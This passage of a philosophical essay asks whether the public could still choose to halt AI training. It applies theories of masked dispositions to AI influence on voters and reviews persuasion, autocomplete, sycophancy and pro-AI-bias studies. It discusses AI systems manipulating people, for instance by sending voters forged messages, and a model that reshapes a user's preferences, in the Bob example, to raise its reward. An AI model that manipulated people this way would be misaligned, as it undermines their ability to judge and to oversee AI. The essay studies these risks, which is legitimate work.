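An obvious difficulty is that Plum does choose for reasons, whereas a mask usually stops something from happening. Turyn answers that the neuroscientists mask Plum's ability and mimic its result at the same time. Suppose a gust of wind blows a golfer's good putt off line, and a jet of water from a sprinkler then knocks the ball back on course and into the hole. The ball went in, as the golfer intended, but not in the way his skill would normally have put it there. Similarly, the neuroscientists interfere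 with the process that would have led Plum from his reasons to a decision, and produce a decision that looks like the outcome of that process.

The comparison isn't perfect, because the putt ends where it would have ended anyway, while Plum would have spared White without the neuroscientists. So the neuroscientists must be mimicking choosing for reasons in general, rather than the choice Plum would have made. This difference makes the example more useful for politics, since manipulators rarely try to produce votes that people would have cast anyway.

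Since masks can be partial, Turyn doesn't think the neuroscientists alone cause the killing. Suppose someone pushes Eric just hard enough that he must fall either into a pile of rubbish or onto a bystander's foot, and he chooses the foot. He is more to blame than Anne, but less than someone who wasn't pushed. Plum's own reasoning contributed to the killing, so Turyn holds him partly to blame.

One could say instead that the button removed Plum's ability to choose. Turyn replies that Plum's powers clearly played some part in the decision, which they couldn't have done if the button had removed them. Turyn also imagines the Hater of Styrofoam stamping on a packed glass at the moment it lands. The glass breaks because he stamped on it, but it was fragile all along. The first reply is better, because the second shows only that something can mask and mimic a disposition at once, and Plum's case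 might still be different.

Pereboom could also change the story so that the neuroscientists give Plum new abilities instead of interfering with his old ones. Turyn thinks this would be far more drastic tampering, of a kind that critics of Pereboom's earlier versions said would destroy agency. Turyn adds that whether a decision comes from someone's own abilities depends partly on its history. Two identical glasses might break in the same way, one because it fell and the other because somebody stamped on it, but only the one that fell would have shown its fragility.

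Turyn accepts that the Plum whom neuroscientists programmed at birth is responsible. By hypothesis, this Plum is otherwise like anyone else, and nothing interferes with him when he decides. His egoistic reasoning is just how his abilities work. Turyn allows in a footnote that this depends on the details. If the programming or a selfish community somehow masked Plum's abilities, the line between the cases where he isn't responsible and those where he is would fall later in the series.

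### A campaign and a childhood

Turyn doesn't discuss AI, but the argument applies to the referendum. Imagine two countries where 60% vote against a halt. In the first, AI systems spend the last three weeks of the campaign working out what each voter fears. They falsely tell a nurse that a halt would switch off her hospital's scanners, and a pensioner that it would wipe out his savings. In the second, nobody sends such messages, but voters grew up with AI tutors and advisers that always left out the case for restraining AI. They give the same reasons for their votes as voters in the first country.

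By Turyn's reasoning, the campaign partly masks the first country's ability to choose a halt. The second country's voters are like the Plum whom neuroscientists programmed at birth, so nothing masks their ability. They could have chosen a halt but declined, so they could truthfully say that humans can still redirect AI, even though the influence on them lasted longer and went deeper. By this test, manipulation over twenty years would be less of an obstacle than manipulation done quickly.

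That is hard to accept, perhaps partly because Turyn designed the test to decide whom to blame. Turyn compares a driver who chose to get drunk with one who was force-fed alcohol and put behind the wheel. Both have masked abilities, but only the first is to blame. Like the first driver, a public that took up AI advisers despite many warnings might deserve blame for the result, without being any better able to redirect AI.

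It is also hard to say when interference becomes programming. The neuroscientists might have pressed their button a minute before Plum began to reason, a month before, or when he was fifteen. Turyn could say that the mask fades gradually over the years, but it isn't clear why time alone should make it fade. Perhaps time helps because it gives Plum chances to see where his selfishness leads and to think again. But then the fading depends on those chances, and someone could go twenty years without getting any.

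Voters who grew up with AI advisers would probably still be consulting them on polling day. One could test how much the advisers were still influencing them by giving some of these voters different advisers for a few months, then asking again whether they favoured a halt. If many then came to favour one, the old advisers had been masking that disposition, regardless of how AI had shaped these voters in childhood.

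On Turyn's account, masks could also be almost everywhere, because anything that weakens a disposition's effect would count as one. Even a smudge on a light bulb would mask the bulb's disposition to give light. Turyn suggests that context could determine how much weakening is needed. In a national referendum, one misleading leaflet would presumably have too small an effect to count as a mask.

### Inside or outside

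The two countries also differ in that the campaign interferes with voters from outside, while the effects of a childhood are inside them. Handfield and Bird, in *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, argue that a thing can't have a disposition if it contains a lasting fink or mask for that disposition. Suppose Lewis's sorcerer stops standing guard and instead enchants the glass to lose its fragile structure whenever something strikes it. Handfield and Bird find it plausible that this glass isn't fragile.

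In their everyday example, Joon is lactose intolerant and adds the enzyme lactase to his milky drinks as an antidote. Jim's body makes its own lactase, and nobody would say that he is also lactose intolerant but carries a permanent antidote.

This view reverses Turyn's verdict on the second country. If its voters' upbringing left them with a lasting habit of dismissing every argument for a halt, the interference is part of them, and they have lost the ability to choose a halt. Someone who thinks masks can be internal could say instead that they still have the ability but it is masked. So the same votes, cast for the same stated reasons, could come from voters whose ability to choose a halt is intact, lost or masked.

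*Powers opposed and intrinsic finks* (Kittle, 2015) describes two examples that Clarke uses to defend internal finks and masks. In one, a strong man acquires an internal property that drains his strength whenever he touches something heavy. In the other, the young Clarke breaks clear of the defenders in a game of American football, runs for the goal, and drops the ball. He was able to score, but his own tendency to drop the ball stopped him.

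Choi objects that this reasoning would commit us to absurd dispositions. If internal masks are possible, we would have to say that aluminium is disposed to rust and that healthy birds are disposed to drop out of the sky. Aluminium has the kind of structure that makes metals rust, but a protective layer of oxide prevents it. Birds are heavy enough to fall, but they stay up because they can fly.

Kittle answers that a disposition has to be specified for particular circumstances, and that some dispositions are stronger than others. A bird is disposed to fall in a vacuum but not in ordinary air. A boy might count as able to score if he would succeed in 30% of his attempts, and as disposed to drop the ball if he would drop it in 20% of his runs. Both can be true of him, but they couldn't be if each required 90%. An internal mask is therefore possible when the opposing dispositions are fairly weak,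 which explains why the football example sounds sensible and the bird example doesn't.

A public could similarly be disposed both to act on sound warnings about AI and to let its advisers talk it out of acting. If it acted on 30% of the warnings and its advisers talked it out of acting on another 20%, it would plausibly have both dispositions. But if the advisers succeeded 95% of the time, it would be odd to still say the public was disposed to act.

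Ashwell (2009), in *Desires and Dispositions*, also argues that one thing can have conflicting dispositions, and applies the idea to desire. Someone can want coffee for its taste and also want to avoid it so they can sleep. Many people presumably like what AI does for them but worry about how it will develop. An AI adviser might encourage the liking without reducing the worry. In that case, a vote against a halt would show which desire was stronger at the time, and the other might be stronger later.

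The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists seven critics of the view that dispositions can't have internal finks. One of them is Bird.

Handfield and Bird's paper still helps with the question of where an object ends, which the glass and its bubble wrap raised earlier. Handfield and Bird return to Bird's pile of uranium and add a fail-safe mechanism that drops the boron rods in. The uranium alone is disposed to melt down. So are the uranium and the raised rods together, although the fail-safe would remove that disposition in time. But the uranium, the rods and the fail-safe together are not disposed to melt down, even though the reactor is the same under all three descriptions.

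The citizens of the second country might be capable of choosing a halt when considered alone, but not when considered together with the AI systems that brief their ministers, draft their laws and summarise their letters. Which group counts as "humanity" depends on whether the AI has become part of how the country thinks. Handfield and Bird point out that being inside something isn't enough to be part of it. A person sitting in an office isn't an intrinsic feature of the office, and a swallowed lead pellet isn't a feature of the person who swallowed it. Software on a ministry's computers may be like the pellet. A rough test is whether the ministry could still do its work without the software. If nobody there could read a budget without it, it is hard to call the software an outside influence.

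How long the arrangement had lasted would matter too, as it did with Fara's nailed-down barrel. A government that could go back to human advisers within a week would still have its own ability to choose a halt, even if the software masked it.

Whether an influence is inside or outside a person can thus indicate how hard it would be to undo, but not whether anything was wrong with it, because whatever people learn ends up inside them. A nurse's training and a cult's teaching both come from outside a person and have lasting effects inside, but we don't usually say that the nurse's training stops her from making up her own mind.

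### How the change came about

The alternative is to look at how the preferences were formed. Steven Lukes argued in *Power: A Radical View* that one can exercise power over people by shaping what they want, so that they never develop the grievance that would have led to a conflict. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, notes that AI systems could have this power and steer civilisation through people's beliefs and preferences. Bales doesn't count this as "disenfranchisement", in which humans no longer influence the shape of civilisation, but says it raises similar issues.

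To apply Lukes's idea, one has to say what people's real interests are, or what they would have wanted if nobody had exercised this power over them. A critic can reply that a theorist who finds false contentment everywhere is just disappointed by how people vote. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) is easier to use here because it describes a particular mechanism, which Elster calls adaptive preference. A fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. He has stopped wanting them because he can't have them, but he doesn't realise that this is the reason.

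Elster distinguished adaptive preferences from preferences that people acquire by learning. A fox who had tasted the grapes and found them sour would still refuse them if someone lowered the branch, while a fox who had only told himself they were sour would probably eat them. A public that believes a halt to AI development is impossible might likewise persuade itself that a halt would be undesirable anyway. One could test this by offering the public a credible agreement that rival governments were ready to sign and inspectors were ready to verify. If enthusiasm for a halt then returned, people had never really changed their minds about whether it was desirable.

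A list of values in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) allows AI systems to influence people through evidence, demonstration and good argument. It rules out exploiting psychological weaknesses, for instance through emotional manipulation or astroturfing (faking a grassroots movement). The false messages to the nurse and the pensioner plainly break these rules. The advisers in the second country may have said nothing false, but the list also treats undisclosed nudging toward a conclusion as violating people's capacity to form their own beliefs, and people who grew up without hearing the case for a halt seem to have been nudged in this way for years.

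*Who's in Charge?* (2026), which classifies conversations between people and AI systems, focuses more on how the listener responds. It defines "value judgment distortion" as a change in someone's sense of right and wrong that doesn't reflect their authentic values. This includes cases where an AI system makes a confident moral judgment and the user adopts it without thinking critically. So the same remark could distort one person's values but help another think, depending on how each responded to it.

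These rules sometimes conflict. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of how well AI assistants support human agency, deducts three points when an assistant subtly steers users away from a value they have stated, for example by raising counterarguments they didn't ask for. But *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* recommends presenting counterevidence as a way to avoid manipulation. Assistants can follow both if they correct users' factual mistakes without trying to change their values, and *HumanAgencyBench* does deduct seven points for failing to point out a factual mistake. That distinction would be hard to apply in a conversation about a halt, where a remark such as "slowing down would cost lives" is partly a prediction and partly a judgment about which risks are worth taking.

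### Approval before, afterwards, and on finding out

Perhaps the people whose preferences changed should decide whether the change was legitimate. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows mathematically how much their verdict depends on when they are asked. In its opening example, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for junk food. The assistant is trained to maximise her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than nagging does. Alice ends up eating badly and approving of it, though her earlier self would have been horrified.

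In the usual mathematical model of an AI system's decisions, one fixed reward function scores each action. Carroll and colleagues let the scores depend on a person's current state of mind, which the system's actions can change. In their simplest example, a system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. Bob now scores this at −100, but would score it at +100 once he believed the theories.

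Suppose the system adds up the scores Bob gives at the time of each dose. He scores the first dose −100 and each later dose 100, so after *n* doses the total is −100 + 100(*n* − 1). This is zero after two doses and positive from the third. Over any longer period, the system's best policy is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist and keep him that way. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems work much like this when they maximise clicks, because each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment. If the system used only Bob's final scores, the incentive would be stronger, because his first objection would no longer count.

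Using only his initial scores would protect him in this case, but the same approach would fail in others. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot that has learned the initial preferences of its user, Charlie, who at first approves of his own unhealthy habits of thought. It would encourage those habits, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. They also adapt Derek Parfit's case of a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would dislike the life. A system that served his initial ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there even though he was miserable.

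They also point out that the same mathematics can describe a different story, in which the influence may look desirable. A child who hates her piano lessons and later loves music has the same pattern of approval as Bob. So approval before and after the change, even taken together, can't distinguish education from manipulation. We could also ask whether people still approve of the change when they learn how it happened.

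| Invented cases | Approves beforehand? | Approves afterwards? | Still approves on finding out how it happened? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reluctant child whose piano lessons give her a love of music | No | Yes | Yes |
| A voter whom a forged message turns against a halt | No | Yes | Probably not |
| A voter who turns against a halt after checking sound evidence from an AI system | Perhaps | Yes | Yes |
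| A voter who grew up with AI advisers that left out the case for a halt | There was no earlier view | Yes | Depends on who explains it |

The test of finding out separates the piano pupil from the voter who saw the forgery, which the other two tests couldn't do. It can mislead, since people sometimes abandon a sound opinion when they learn that a company they dislike paid for the advertisement. It is least reliable for the last voter, who would judge the advisers by standards that came from them. Sahoo's reflexivity problem arises here too, because people who learn that AI shaped their culture may approve of its influence.

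To test that voter fairly, someone other than the advisers would have to present the missing case for a halt and tell the voter that it had been missing. But that would test something slightly different, whether the voter can still respond to reasons. Clarke suggests that free will may require dispositions to recognise reasons and to become motivated by them. If someone can't be moved by good reasons to do a thing, they are probably not free to do it.

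This seems to me the right test of ability, and it makes the disagreement about the second country easier to resolve. Turyn's verdict on the Plum whom neuroscientists programmed at birth assumes that he is otherwise like anyone else, and most people can change their minds. If a fair number of the second country's voters changed their minds after properly hearing the case for a halt, the country still had the ability to choose one. If hardly any of them could take the case seriously, however well it was put, Handfield and Bird's verdict is more plausible, and the country had lost that ability. The advisers would have wronged the voters either way, since influence can be wrongful even when it leaves people's abilities intact.

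### Whether this only protects the status quo

One might object that describing AI's influence as masking or manipulation merely gives special authority to whatever people happened to want before they had AI advisers. Parents, priests, teachers and advertisers had already shaped those preferences, sometimes in disreputable ways.

Carroll and colleagues lend the objection some support by showing that protecting people's present preferences can trap them in those preferences. Suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when a system learns what he wants. If the system keeps acting on those initial preferences, it will keep feeding him conspiracy theories, and if he somehow stopped believing them, it would convert him back. Relearning his preferences periodically might not help, since by then he would ask for more conspiracy theories. *HumanAgencyBench* has a milder version of this problem,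 because it takes the user's stated values as the baseline and so deducts points for unsolicited counterarguments.

A more flexible baseline is what people would have wanted if the AI system had never existed. This allows for changes of mind that the system didn't cause. But Carroll and colleagues object that it rules out AI ever improving people's preferences, although an educational assistant or a therapy chatbot exists largely to influence its users. The baseline would also become harder to work out over time. By 2045 nobody would know what the public would have wanted without AI, just as we don't know what people would want today if nobody had invented television.

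Carroll and colleagues also propose a stricter rule, which permits influence only if every state of mind the person could end up in would rate the result at least as highly as having no AI system at all. This avoids the need to say which influences are legitimate. But in Bob's case it leaves the system with nothing to do, and in a referendum it would rule out almost all persuasion, since a person who favours a halt would seldom be pleased by the same result as the person they might become. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of defining what an AI system should aim at when preferences can change, and find that each either encourages undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose wants are changing even though they have no theory of how to do it.

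The claim that humans could still redirect AI requires only that people could still come to want a halt if there were good reasons for one. This is consistent with the objection, which is right that the preferences people had before AI deserve no special protection. Most older influences left room for such a change of mind because they competed with one another. A child might hear one thing from a parent, another from a teacher and a third from friends. We doubt that people's professed preferences show what they were able to choose when a single authority controlled their schools, newspapers and churches. Preferences shaped by AI advisers would deserve the same doubt if a few similar systems replaced most other influences, even if each piece of advice was no worse than a parent's.

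*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) proposes a standard for collective decisions that doesn't favour any particular set of preferences. It argues that people must be able to challenge important decisions through recognised procedures, and that a solution without this is unacceptable, however efficient it is. The requirement would hold even for a superintelligence that could predict every consequence of its actions. So an AI system that knew how a fair referendum would turn out still wouldn't be allowed to skip it.

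Opponents of AI have to meet the same standard. If an AI system used forged accident reports to frighten voters into supporting a halt, training might stop. But the voters' ability to choose for reasons would be as masked as Plum's, so the result would not be evidence that they could have chosen a halt on their own.

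## Evidence on whether AI is weakening the public's readiness to choose

Researchers could test whether good reasons for restraining AI would still move people, but most have measured how far AI can shift people's opinions, which is easier. A change of opinion doesn't mean that someone has lost the ability to choose. A voter whom a chatbot talks out of supporting a halt may still be able to change her mind again next week. It is also possible for a voter to stop listening to anyone without her opinion moving at all. The persuasion experiments are still relevant to the choosing step, mainly for their findings on how long the shifts last and whether people notice them.

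### What a few minutes with a chatbot can do

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran the largest experiments, with 76,977 adults in the UK and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked for an average of nine minutes with a chatbot instructed to persuade them, and then rated the statement again. They typically ended up 9.4 points closer to the chatbot's position than people who had no such conversation. The researchers estimated that a chatbot with every advantage they tested would move people by 15.9 points, or by 26.5 points if they initially disagreed.

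Checkable claims accounted for most of the chatbots' persuasive effect. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, whereas tailoring the conversation to the individual never added more than a point. But the most persuasive chatbots also tended to be the least accurate. When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to use information in its arguments, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

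Votes for president are harder to shift. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, randomly assigned US citizens to a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, explain that the chatbots raised support for their candidate by only 2 to 3 points out of 100, though that is still more than political advertising usually does. In a similar experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, the shift reached double figures, presumably because people had less firm opinions about psychedelics than about Trump. A referendum on halting AI training would probably be more like the ballot measure, because few voters have spent years forming an opinion on it.

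Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with skilled human persuaders. Their elite debaters, four of whom had been world champions, chose the issues and had about eight paid hours to research them. AI still moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Among people who had opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking with AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with a human.

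If a chatbot had the same success with supporters of a halt, one conversation with each of them could cut support from 60% to about 31%. But the conversations in the experiment typically lasted 14 minutes. A campaign would have to get every supporter to complete one shortly before polling day, because the effects fade, and those supporters would have to hear little from the other side.

| Experiment | Participants | Shift straight afterwards (0–100 scale) | What remained |
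|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | 76,977 UK adults, on 707 issues | 9.4 points in the average condition | 36–42% of the effect after a month (GPT-4o only) |
| Lin and colleagues, US election | 2,306 US citizens | 2–3 points | About a third after a month |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | 2,782 people surveyed again, on UK policy issues | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after 5–10 months |

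Most people in the 2026 experiments had therefore drifted back towards their old opinions within a year. This is somewhat reassuring, since it suggests that a conversation with AI doesn't usually change opinions permanently. Anyone who wanted to use AI to make the change last would have to keep the conversations going.

That may not be difficult when hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week. If the 1.9 points left by each conversation added up, ten conversations would move someone 19 points. They probably don't add up fully, because arguments lose force with repetition and people hear other views in between. None of these researchers tested months of regular persuasion, which would most resemble relying on an AI adviser.

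Participants in the election experiments also paid attention to the chatbot under artificial conditions. They knew that it would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), and they stayed for the conversation anyway. Vargiu and Nai point out that real voters can ignore a chatbot and that many other messages compete with it.

### Opinions and actions

A halt would need people to vote, sign petitions and put pressure on politicians, so AI might weaken the choosing step by making them passive, whatever it did to their opinions. Lin and colleagues have some evidence on this, because they asked participants how likely they were to vote. Trump and Harris supporters became between 2 and 3 points more likely to vote after talking with their own candidate's chatbot. The other candidate's chatbot didn't make them measurably less likely to vote. The conversations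 changed some people's choice of candidate, then, but left them as ready to make one. (The chatbots weren't trying to keep anyone at home. One with instructions to do that might succeed.)

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 people that measured attitudes as well as actions such as donating money and signing real petitions. AI raised petition signing by 19.7 percentage points, but the researchers found no evidence that its effects on attitudes correlated with its effects on behaviour.

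This makes it harder to track the choosing step through opinion polls. People might keep telling pollsters they want a halt while AI makes them less likely to act. The reverse could also happen, since the same techniques could presumably get people to sign a petition for a halt as easily as one against it.

None of these experiments singled out AI policy, which may be an unusual topic. People might discount a chatbot's arguments against restraining AI because it has an obvious connection with the companies that would lose from restraints, though they can only discount a bias they know about. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* provides some support for such discounting. In that experiment, people discussed economic misconceptions with ChatGPT, which was instructed to persuade them of academic economists' views, and it was less persuasive when they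 thought it was politically biased.

### Influence that people don't notice

Writing assistants can influence opinion less openly than chatbots that argue. The information scientist Maurice Jakesch asked more than 1,500 people to write a paragraph on whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them an AI assistant whose suggestions favoured one side. Waldron (*Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, 2023) reports that these people were twice as likely as those who wrote without AI to write a paragraph agreeing with the assistant. They were also more likely to say afterwards that they held the same opinion.

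In March 2026, Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues at Cornell reported further experiments with about 2,500 people. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* lists the death penalty, standardised tests in education and whether felons should vote among the topics. The AI assistant's suggested sentence endings favoured one side. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports that people moved about half a point towards that side on a scale from 1 to 5, and that most noticed neither the bias nor the change in their own opinions. Half a point is an eighth of the scale, roughly as far as the more persuasive chatbots moved people.

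The researchers warned people about the bias, either before or after they wrote, but the warnings didn't prevent the shift. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* adds that the suggestions had more effect than giving people arguments to read. The researchers attribute the effect to people writing the biased views themselves, since writing something down can change what one believes. This explanation is incomplete if, as Particle.news reports, people's opinions moved even when they hadn't accepted the suggested text. Perhaps reading a suggestion and rejecting it is enough to direct someone's thoughts.

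*Reactive Writers (2026)*, which draws on interviews with 19 people and records of 1,291 writing sessions, describes how this could happen. Writers often read the AI's suggestions before they had finished working out their own ideas, then developed the ideas it suggested. They didn't notice the influence, and they felt in full control because they could edit the text.

In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 UK adults gave their opinions on political issues, and an AI model turned each opinion into a paragraph. Participants could then edit the paragraph until it reflected what they thought. They changed only 23% of the paragraphs, and most of those changes were small.

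There is a resemblance here to the redirection claim. It was true all along that the text would have changed if the writers had chosen to change it, and knowing this made them feel secure. But the AI's suggestions had already affected what they would choose to write. (Some of the people who left their paragraphs alone no doubt did so because the AI had got them right.)

AI could also distort a collective choice without changing anyone's mind. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion (2026)* had language models draft social media posts from people's arguments and improve posts that people had already written. It describes a model that shifted the opinions expressed in the posts in favour of whatever the topic was, from feminism to Donald Trump. If many people used the same model to polish their posts about AI, everyone would get a false impression of what others thought, which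 could discourage supporters of a halt from pressing for one.

### What people ask chatbots for

Experiments can show what AI is able to do to people, but not how often this happens. *Who's in Charge?*, a study partly by Anthropic researchers, comes closer to measuring that. It used AI to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, from one week in December 2025. The researchers looked for conversations that could distort users' beliefs or value judgments, or lead users to hand over decisions that depend on their values.

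Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, at 0.076%, was conversations that could seriously distort someone's picture of reality. With moderate cases included, the rate was about 8% for conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and about 5% for society and culture, which is probably the closest category to politics. It was below 1% for software development, which made up around 40% of all use.

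The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm. People seemed to have taken up false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and acted against their own values in 0.018%. The researchers found no case of a distorted value judgment, but they could see only one conversation at a time. Someone who followed AI's advice and regretted it a month later, or who never realised that it had affected them, wouldn't appear in the figures.

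Sahoo argues that people can't recognise when AI has changed what they value. But some users who had sent messages written by Claude regretted it immediately and wrote things like "it wasn't me", so they had noticed the influence and objected to it. Most of the people who had come to believe in conspiracies went on believing in them, and users rated those conversations favourably more often than usual. People may find it easier to notice that a message doesn't sound like them than that a belief is false. Sahoo's worry seems to fit the conspiracy cases better than the regretted messages, though *Memetic Capture* presents no data for it.

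These figures can't show that people are losing the ability to choose. The researchers say their definition of disempowerment "concerns outcomes, not capacities". In their example, a person who values a forest is short of time and asks AI to write a public comment on a plan to clear it. The comment misstates the person's view, but they could still have written their own.

Among conversations that users chose to rate, potentially disempowering ones became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers couldn't tell whether this was because AI affected people more, different people were giving ratings, or users had become more willing to talk about their troubles.

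Flattery might weaken the public's readiness to choose more than persuasion does. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reports that chatbots are 49% more likely than people to affirm the view of someone who asks for advice. In the experiments it describes, flattering advice about personal conflicts left people more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise.

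Nobody in those experiments was discussing AI policy. If the same effect occurred in discussions of it, a flattering chatbot would presumably encourage supporters and opponents of a halt equally. The balance of opinion might not change, but both groups would become harder to persuade with good reasons.

Some evidence also suggests that AI models favour AI. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) found that models asked for many kinds of advice recommended AI-related options disproportionately often. Proprietary models did so almost every time. The models also overestimated salaries for AI jobs relative to similar jobs outside AI.

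Trabelsi and colleagues tested models, so their results don't show whether anyone took the advice. But people who followed a recommendation to work in AI would have a financial reason to oppose a halt, even if no chatbot ever mentioned restraining AI to them.

### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

People can become attached to an AI system as well as dependent on it for information. In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. GPT-4o had a warm and often flattering manner, and some users had come to think of it as a friend or partner. They protested, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. It didn't withdraw GPT-5 or restore GPT-4o for free users.

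In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and said that only 0.1% of users were still choosing it each day. Users protested again, but this time the company went ahead.

These users were still able to choose. They knew what they wanted, organised quickly and, on the first occasion, partly got their way. Their attachment affected which choice they made. Politicians who proposed to switch off a popular AI system would face opposition from people like them, and even 0.1% of ChatGPT's users is a lot of people.

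The people who objected to losing GPT-4o were objecting to a company that kept replacing its models with more advanced ones, so it would be a mistake to count them as opponents of a halt to training. If governments had halted the training of more capable models in 2024, there would have been no GPT-5 to replace GPT-4o. Attachment to existing systems makes it harder to choose to shut them down, but it might make it slightly easier to choose to stop training more capable ones.

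### People who push back

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that writers on gradual disempowerment have left out most of the ways in which people resist. In their scenarios, each effect of AI makes the next one worse, and almost nothing counteracts this. Jedlička objects that major technologies have repeatedly provoked organised opposition. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. People have already gone on hunger strike against AI and tried to sabotage models by corrupting their training data, and some union contracts restrict the use of AI. The workers whom AI threatens are often highly skilled, so they may organise better than the Luddites did.

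Jedlička also appeals to reactance, the psychological theory that people become motivated to restore a freedom they value when they feel someone is threatening it. An AI system that people found too controlling could turn some of them against AI, while others might become attached to it. Jedlička imagines a conflict between "AI-loyalists", including people whose jobs depend on AI, and radicals who want to restrict it. Even the expectation of superintelligence could produce enough opposition to redirect AI before superintelligence arrived.

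Kulveit and colleagues do consider some resistance, from people who turn to the state to protect their jobs. But Jedlička is right that it would be odd for a whole society to lose its influence without a serious fight.

Jedlička admits that present protests are too small to stop the spread of AI, and that a failed uprising could entrench the existing order. The Luddites clearly chose to resist, but the machines stayed. Their example supports the view that people would still choose to resist, but gives little reason to think that resistance would be enough.

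Reactance is also limited because it depends on people feeling interfered with. A bossy AI system might provoke it. The writing assistants didn't, because most people didn't realise their opinions were changing, and even a warning didn't help. So the psychological defence that Jedlička describes may work best against clumsy influence and leave people exposed when the influence feels like help.

The US midterm elections of November 2026 are better evidence than the Luddites, because AI was already in wide use when the elections happened. AI was a newly prominent issue. *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, by the law firm WilmerHale, describes candidates of both parties campaigning on job losses, children's use of chatbots, and electricity bills that people blamed on data centres.

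*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, an analysis in the publication Transformer that month, judged that the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly while groups favouring AI safety did well. It concluded that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, although AI seemed to have decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

The industry's groups should have done better than they did if AI had already made the public incapable of objecting to it. The elections suggest that complaints about AI can still reach candidates and affect what they promise. But the complaints were mostly about harms people could see in their bills, jobs and children, whereas Sahoo worries about harms they can't see. The elections also weren't a vote on halting AI, so they show that the choosing step is working but not whether the public would choose a halt.

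Polls provide similar evidence. Most Americans in October's Associated Press-NORC poll thought that AI was developing too fast. The Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans who felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 37% in 2021 to 50% in 2025, even as chatbots became an everyday tool.

A poll can't show what people would have thought if they had never used AI. Perhaps even more of them would have been worried. It also can't show whether people weighed the evidence or have simply become fixed in their dislike. A public that nothing could persuade to accept AI would have a damaged ability to choose too.

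### The test that would tell

The most informative experiment would test whether people who rely on AI for information respond less than others to good evidence that AI is causing harm. None of the researchers above ran it. The figures below are invented to show why measuring opinions isn't a substitute.

| Invented figures | Support for a halt at first | Support after sound evidence of harm | Rise |
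|---|---|---|---|
| People without AI advisers | 50% | 65% | 15 points |
| People whose AI advisers changed their opinions | 35% | 50% | 15 points |
| People whose AI advisers made them less responsive | 50% | 53% | 3 points |

An ordinary poll would cause concern about the people whose opinions had changed, because their support for a halt starts 15 points lower, even though they respond to evidence as much as anyone else. The people who had become less responsive would give normal answers, so a researcher would find the problem only by giving them a reason to change their minds.

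The researchers would have to assign AI advisers at random, because people who already rely on AI tend to like it and might resist bad news about it for that reason alone. The experiment would also need to last for months, because a habit of relying on AI takes time to form.

Participants should also see some bad evidence, such as a fabricated accident report. If people with AI advisers ignored the fabricated report but took the sound evidence seriously, the advisers would have improved their judgment. If they ignored both, something would be wrong. Including evidence about another industry would help determine whether they had become less responsive in general or only about AI.

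Existing experiments offer a few hints about the result. In their 2026 comparison of AI with expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and that people's sense of having been lied to was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were false. People may be failing to respond to good reasons, but this weakness seems to be old, since the number of claims also predicted how persuasive the human debaters and canvassers were. The data show no sign that AI caused the weakness, though AI can exploit it by producing claims faster.

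The flattery experiments are more relevant, since people became more confident after an AI system agreed with them. A researcher could fairly easily extend these experiments by having people discuss AI policy with a flattering chatbot for a few weeks, then showing them strong evidence against their views.

The longer experiment is also feasible. Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 people again up to ten months after they had talked with AI, which is about the size and length the experiment would need. It may become harder to run, because it requires a comparison group willing to go without AI advice for months, and such people may be harder to find each year.

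## Evidence on whether a decision to change course would take effect

Even if the public still responded to good reasons and chose to halt AI training, training could continue anyway. Whether a decision to stop takes effect is easier to study than whether the public would make one, because several companies and one regulator decided in 2026 to stop some AI activity, and we can see what happened next. None of them attempted anything as large as a worldwide halt to training.

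### Stopping a single job

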